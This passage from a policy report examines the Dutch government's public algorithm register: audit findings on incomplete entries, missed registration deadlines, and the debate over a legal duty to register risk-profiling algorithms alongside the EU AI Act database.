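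In 2025 the Interior Ministry asked the Government Audit Service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The auditors reviewed 37 entries from ten central government organisations, and the ministry's digital government site published their report on 23 October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a summary on a news site for municipalities, the organisations almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but the fields about substance usually did not follow the publication standard. In the field for weighing advantages and drawbacks, organisations listed almost only advantages. They left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of the entries. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

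As with Rotterdam's entry, an empty field does not prove that no assessment was done, but a second study by the same auditors suggests that some organisations lack the paperwork. Only three of eight central government organisations could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. Two years earlier, Open State found a similar weakness in the wider register, where only 127 of the 610 entries mentioned a data protection impact assessment. The auditors' sample is small and contains no municipalities, so the "two thirds" figure may not hold for the whole register.

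Some organisations had already started to make their entries easier to read. By 2025 the Justice Ministry had a project group that helped its organisations write entries in simple Dutch that an intermediate learner could understand.

The auditors also found that entries were missing partly because five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. Two of them called this a blind spot. The organisations were not always sure whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. The publication standard indicates that the user should, but the auditors advised the ministry to issue clear guidelines. This problem could be worse in municipalities, which often depend on suppliers for their software.

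### Deadlines and results

The government set its first deadline on 15 February 2023, when, according to Compact, Van Huffelen promised parliament that information on all government algorithms would be public by the end of that year. Judging by Open State's figures, the register had about 287 entries at the end of 2023. By July 2023 Van Huffelen had already replaced the promise with a narrower one, a register containing all high-risk AI in 2025. In December 2023 the ministries promised to bring the register fully up to date in 2025, giving priority to the most impactful algorithms.

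In September 2025 the Interior Ministry told parliament that the ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. Some ministries had already pushed back their dates for registering impactful algorithms. The Economic Affairs Ministry wanted each of its organisations to publish at least one such algorithm by the end of 2025, if it had any, and aimed for an updated register in March 2026. The Education Ministry, which had five entries in May 2025, expected its units to finish only their inventories by the end of the year.

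The promise of a complete register in 2025 was clearly not kept, since the benefits agency alone had postponed more than half of its impactful algorithms to 2026. It is harder to tell whether the narrower deadline for high-risk AI was met, because the dashboard doesn't show how many high-risk systems are still missing. High-risk entries rose from 25 in December 2024 to 41 in June 2026, but that total includes municipal systems and at least one retired model, Rotterdam's.

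Government bodies classify their own systems, so a ministry can also meet the deadline by concluding that it has nothing to register. The finance and education ministries both reported no high-risk systems in 2025. They may well be right, because much of their software is rule-based. But the Court of Audit warned that government bodies have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, which brings strict obligations under the AI Act. Ewout Irrgang of the Court repeated the warning to the broadcaster NOS, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

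The government has responded to complaints about gaps by saying that it launched the register early on purpose. Van Huffelen told Dekker-Abdulaziz and Azarkan that it had not seemed right to wait until everything was perfect and every algorithm was known. This is a good defence of the short list at launch, because an early register gave users something to criticise and entries take time to prepare. Compact expected several days of work per algorithm. It is a weaker defence of gaps four years later, and Van Huffelen conceded in the same answer that the register achieves its goal only when it contains all relevant algorithms.

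The government can also point to growth. The Interior Ministry counted 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and almost half as many again by September, when there were 1,000. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the government website Digital Government, praised the more than 500 participating organisations, although more than 80 of the municipalities among them had published nothing. According to the register's monthly figures, growth sped up before the deadline, with 81 new entries in December 2025, then slowed to between 20 and 34 a month from January to May 2026.

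More than half of the entries added between December 2024 and June 2026 were in the optional category. The number of impactful algorithms still rose from 286 to 653, or by about 20 a month. At that rate, the register would take another 30 years to reach 8,000, the total implied by half of Open State's average.

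## Should registration be compulsory?

### Who is asking for what

The most far-reaching demand comes from Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), a briefing on what the government had done about algorithms since the childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty wants a compulsory and complete register that includes police and national security algorithms, for which the cabinet was planning exceptions. It also wants each entry to include the assumptions behind the algorithm, its accuracy, its training data, the results of regular evaluations and the built-in safeguards. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Amnesty wanted public bodies to be required to register at least the algorithms with a major effect on people's lives. Its 2024 report on DUO focused on risk profiling itself.

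On 22 June 2023, the day after the first reports about DUO, Bits of Freedom sent a position paper to the Data Protection Authority. The group asked the authority to enforce transparency, fine organisations that cannot show they obey the law, and deal directly with citizens' complaints. The paper does not mention the register, so it does not show whether Bits of Freedom then saw the register as the way to enforce transparency.

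Algorithm Audit, the foundation that studied DUO's profile, is known for criticising how public bodies test risk profiles, not for complaining about gaps in the register. But it helped with a proposal for compulsory registration. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann credit the foundation's advice and support in *Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to a bill they put out for public consultation in autumn 2025. Their bill would make public bodies register every risk-profiling algorithm. This duty is much narrower than the one Amnesty wants, because it leaves out impactful algorithms that do not estimate a risk of rule-breaking or select people for checks.

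### How the government moved away from a duty

When the cabinet announced compulsory registration in October 2022, it expected the duty to start in 2024 at the earliest. According to Amnesty International, the government's digital work programme set the end of 2025 as the deadline. In June 2023 parliament adopted a motion by the MP Dekker-Abdulaziz to make registration compulsory for new high-risk algorithms. But a month later, in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the government described a duty ahead of the AI Act as only "possible".

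In January 2025 MPs asked the state secretary to examine whether a legal duty to register algorithms would be advisable. They also kept pressing for voluntary registration. The February motion by Six Dijkstra (2025) called for a plan from every ministry and for a progress report at the end of the year. In May the MP Van Nispen used a motion to repeat the request to publish risk-profiling algorithms, because the government had not carried it out.

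In June, Interior Ministry officials advised against making registration compulsory. In the *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), they warned that it would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require expensive supervision. State Secretary Van Marum followed this advice in September and told parliament that compulsory registration was "not (yet)" opportune.

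Van Marum planned to rely on audits instead. The Interior Ministry would turn its guidelines on responsible algorithm use into standards that an independent IT auditor could check. The leaders of a public body would then answer for the auditor's statement to their elected council or board, and this would form the basis for accountability to national supervisors. The officials called the plan "binding self-regulation", although the letter to parliament set no penalty for leaving algorithms out of the register.

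The position was the same in the Interior Ministry's letter *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (12 June 2026). In it, Van Marum's successor, Van der Burg, promised to continue filling the register and developing the audit standards, but did not announce a duty to register. The ministry would separately study whether risk selection itself sometimes needs a specific basis in law. It also promised parliament an update in October 2026 on possible changes to the general administrative law act, which governs how public bodies must explain their decisions.

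### The case for a duty

The argument for compulsory registration has four premises:

1. People cannot contest an algorithm they do not know about.
2. Voluntary registration leaves out the most sensitive algorithms.
3. A legal duty would bring those algorithms into the register.
4. Registration helps to prevent harm.

All four are plausible, but each faces a serious objection.

#### Would people find out from the register?

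Bits of Freedom wrote that people harmed by an algorithm often suspect something is wrong but cannot prove it. Amnesty added that a preventive check often involves no formal decision, so the person checked never learns that an algorithm played a part.

The objection to compulsory registration is that hardly anyone looks at the register, which had about 400 visitors a week in 2023. Visitors also have to work out which organisation and which entry to look for. A letter to the person concerned would be far more direct. In March 2025 parliament adopted a motion by Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asking the government always to tell people when automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The Interior Ministry largely accepted this in November. If a risk score prompts a check and the check leads to a decision, the decision must mention the risk selection.

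Public bodies interviewed for the study behind the June 2026 letter said that their decisions did not yet mention risk selection, though some were working on it. Several had warned the ministry that individual notices would require major changes to their systems and letters, and that some organisations might never manage them fully.

Even a perfect system of notices would miss some people. Someone who gets a home visit that finds nothing wrong may receive no decision, and so no notice. The ministry also gives no priority to individual notices when an organisation uses risk selection to correct mistakes or offer help. This would exclude parents whom the benefits agency selects for guidance on repayments, although the Court of Audit worried that their answers could reach fraud investigators. The ministry acknowledges that the same systems sometimes combine service and enforcement.

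The ministry would like each decision to link to general information about the tool, for example in the register, but a tool needs an entry before a decision can link to it there. The low visitor numbers are therefore a good reason to send notices but a weak argument against registration. A single lawyer or journalist who finds an entry can also use it on behalf of many people who have never heard of the website.

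#### Does voluntary registration leave out the sensitive algorithms?

Tilburg's missing profiling algorithms and the benefits agency's unregistered list support this premise. *Algorithm Registers*, a study of the Dutch registers by Nieuwenhuizen (2025), also supports it, finding that public organisations disclose information selectively.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to the national register's growth from just over 200 entries in November 2023 to 1,450 in June 2026. Amnesty International was therefore too pessimistic about voluntary registration in general when it predicted in 2023 that encouraging public bodies to set up their own registers would achieve nothing without a duty to do so. The ministries made progress too. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that an inventory completed in mid-August 2025 found 357 algorithms at the ministries and their organisations, of which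 about 273, or 76 per cent, were in the register.

But the 76 per cent figure leaves out any algorithms that the organisations overlooked, and it includes optional entries. The total can also grow while organisations disclose selectively, because an organisation can publish ten harmless tools and withhold the one it expects to cause trouble. Voluntary registration has clearly worked for customs, but the case for making it compulsory depends on the organisations that do not follow that example.

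#### Would a duty close the gap?

Even if registration were compulsory, organisations could not register algorithms they do not know they have. Half of the organisations examined by the Government Audit Service had no process for registering purchased algorithms. The researchers behind the June 2026 letter also suspected that some bodies fail to recognise their risk-selection tools, and the Interior Ministry got the same impression from its talks with these bodies. One reason is that risk selection can be hard to distinguish from ordinary selection. For example, software that puts the oldest applications first is only sorting them. If it puts applications from self-employed people first because they more often contain errors, it is selecting by risk, but the staff who use it may see both as ways of organising the work.

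Some public bodies would probably ignore a legal duty to register their algorithms. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data, yet the benefits agency had no up-to-date assessment for its algorithm.

Still, a duty could help with some of this confusion, because Parliament would have to define what belongs in the register. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann offer a definition in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*. They define a risk-profiling algorithm as a set of rules and instructions by which a computer estimates the risk that someone has broken a rule, or makes or prepares a decision to select someone. The MPs added "prepares" after informal talks with staff of the Data Protection Authority, because preparation can determine the outcome. DUO's profile would clearly meet the definition, even though an employee made the final choice. The bill also covers the profiling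 of companies.

A duty would also allow enforcement. Under the bill, the Data Protection Authority would supervise risk-profiling algorithms, and according to the memorandum, organisations could face fines and enforcement orders. They would have to stop using any algorithm that failed to meet the requirements. This could lead an organisation like the benefits agency to give registration higher priority. The Ministry of Finance (2025) said the agency had fallen behind partly for lack of staff, so it might take staff away from repairing the algorithms to work on registration.

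One of the officials' three objections is that supervision would cost money. It would, but the Interior Ministry wrote in its September 2025 letter that complete and correct registration "stands or falls with solid supervision". If so, the voluntary system needs supervision too. The audits also cost money, and an auditor who checks only the published entries will not find the missing ones. To find those, the auditor would have to look through purchasing records or question the staff who select files.

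A legal duty to register could slow registration if organisations waited for the final legal definition. This argument was stronger in 2022 than in 2025, when a law could have built on the existing standard and its three categories. Organisations could also register algorithms while parliament debated the bill.

The most convincing objection to a general duty to register is the time and money it would take. Preparing an entry can take several days, and a small municipality might have to do this for algorithms that nobody worries about. The objection is much weaker against a duty limited to risk profiling, since any organisation that scores people to decide whom to check should already have most of the information an entry requires.

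#### Would registration prevent harm?

The best evidence on how the registers work in practice comes from Nieuwenhuizen's study, which draws on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people from public organisations that fill the registers and from the supervisors and civil society watchdogs who might use them. The watchdogs and supervisors did not find the registers useful. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the registers are not currently a meaningful tool for transparency, though they are a meaningful "box-ticking exercise" for public organisations.

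"Meaningful" refers to effects inside the organisations. Nieuwenhuizen found that a register could have a disciplining effect and contribute to more responsible use. This might happen when an official who has to describe an algorithm's risks in public discovers that nobody has assessed them and asks for an assessment before publishing the entry. But the study describes this effect as potential, and interviews cannot show how often it prevents harm.

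Opponents of compulsory registration can argue that forcing organisations to fill in a register that watchdogs do not use would only produce more paperwork. Supporters can reply that watchdogs have little use for a register from which organisations may omit whatever they like. Supporters seem right that selective disclosure makes the register less useful, but compulsory registration would not by itself make entries more informative. The Government Audit Service found many uninformative entries from organisations that had registered voluntarily, and reluctant organisations are unlikely to do better.

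Publicity can get an algorithm withdrawn. In its 2023 briefing, Amnesty International describes a tool that the police had used since 2015 to estimate who would commit violence. Until 2017, the tool gave higher scores to people with an Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background. The investigative platform Follow the Money wrote about it on 23 August 2023 and reported two days later that the police were abandoning it. DUO dropped its profile just as quickly. But in both cases the pressure came from journalists, and DUO's criteria had been public for years without causing alarm.

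DUO had lacked evidence of how the criteria affected different groups of students. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann recognise this problem, writing that an entry does not mean an organisation is using an algorithm responsibly. Their bill would require a body to test a profile for unequal effects on protected groups, compare the profile's results with those of a random sample, and publish both in the register. An independent party would check that the body met the requirements before it started using the profile.

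This would have made an entry for DUO's profile much more informative, but it might not have revealed the whole problem, because the gap between groups widened most when staff picked students by hand. The memorandum contains sensible rules for that step, including a ban on selecting further by criteria other than the agreed ones, but the MPs chose not to put them in the bill's articles. Registration is therefore much more likely to prevent harm if it comes with a duty to test the whole selection process.

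#### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

In November 2025 the Interior Ministry accepted that the risk of evasion can be a reason to publish an entry without the indicators that people could manipulate, or to publish no entry. An organisation that does either must be able to justify it.

The objection is stronger for some indicators than for others. Fraudsters cannot change their age to lower a score, but they can easily stop handing in forms late after reading that lateness adds points. A body could therefore reasonably disclose that it uses age and withhold that it uses lateness. It could almost always disclose that the profile exists, what it is for and which organisation uses it, because none of this would help anyone avoid a check. Random checks also help, since nobody can avoid them by changing their behaviour. As a rule of thumb, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann suggest selecting 10 per cent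 of cases without the algorithm.

Police and intelligence work is a harder case, because even the existence of a tool may be sensitive. Amnesty argues that these algorithms need more safeguards than others because they can affect a person's liberty and right to a fair trial. This is a good reason for independent scrutiny, but not always for publication. The bill's sponsors propose that members of parliament should be able to see such information confidentially, so someone outside the organisation would know about the algorithm even if the public did not.

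If registration were compulsory with narrow exceptions, a government body that left out a sensitive algorithm would at least have to defend that decision to a supervisor. The fraud objection is therefore mainly a reason to limit what an entry contains, and only rarely a reason to omit the entry.

### What the EU database will require

The AI Act has its own registration duty. Suppliers must enter most kinds of high-risk AI system in an EU database before putting them on the market, and public bodies must register their use of such a system before they start using it. They must include summaries of their fundamental rights assessment and any data protection assessment, information that Dutch bodies often leave out of the national register. Public bodies may not use a system that the supplier should have registered but did not. Most of the database will be public, but entries on law enforcement,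 migration and border control will go into a closed section. Before the EU adopted the Act, the Economic Affairs Ministry expected that public bodies could meet part of this duty through a national register.

The starting date of the registration duty is less certain. Under the Act's original timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that public bodies start using from then on, while older systems have until 2030. In November 2025 the Interior Ministry gave the same dates for the related duty to inform people about high-risk AI. But later that month the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

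Whenever it takes effect, the EU duty will not cover a simple scoring rule, because hand-written rules do not count as AI under the Act. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann add that this holds even if experts base those rules on an analysis of data. The duty would therefore cover a model like Rotterdam's, which learned from data, but not DUO's profile.

Most of the algorithms the ministries found in 2025 are also outside the EU duty. Their inventory contained 13 high-risk AI systems, 247 impactful algorithms and 97 others. The duty would apply only to the 13 high-risk systems, which are 5 per cent of the 260 algorithms in the two main categories. (The memorandum's introduction gives 13 out of 273, but 273 appears to be the number of published algorithms.)

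Six Dijkstra and Kathmann designed their bill for this gap. It applies to risk-profiling algorithms that the AI Act does not cover, and it would extend to those already in use from a date the government sets later. The Interior Ministry did not mention the bill in its June 2026 letter on risk selection. Without such a law, a town that scores welfare recipients with a hand-written points table can still choose whether to register the table.
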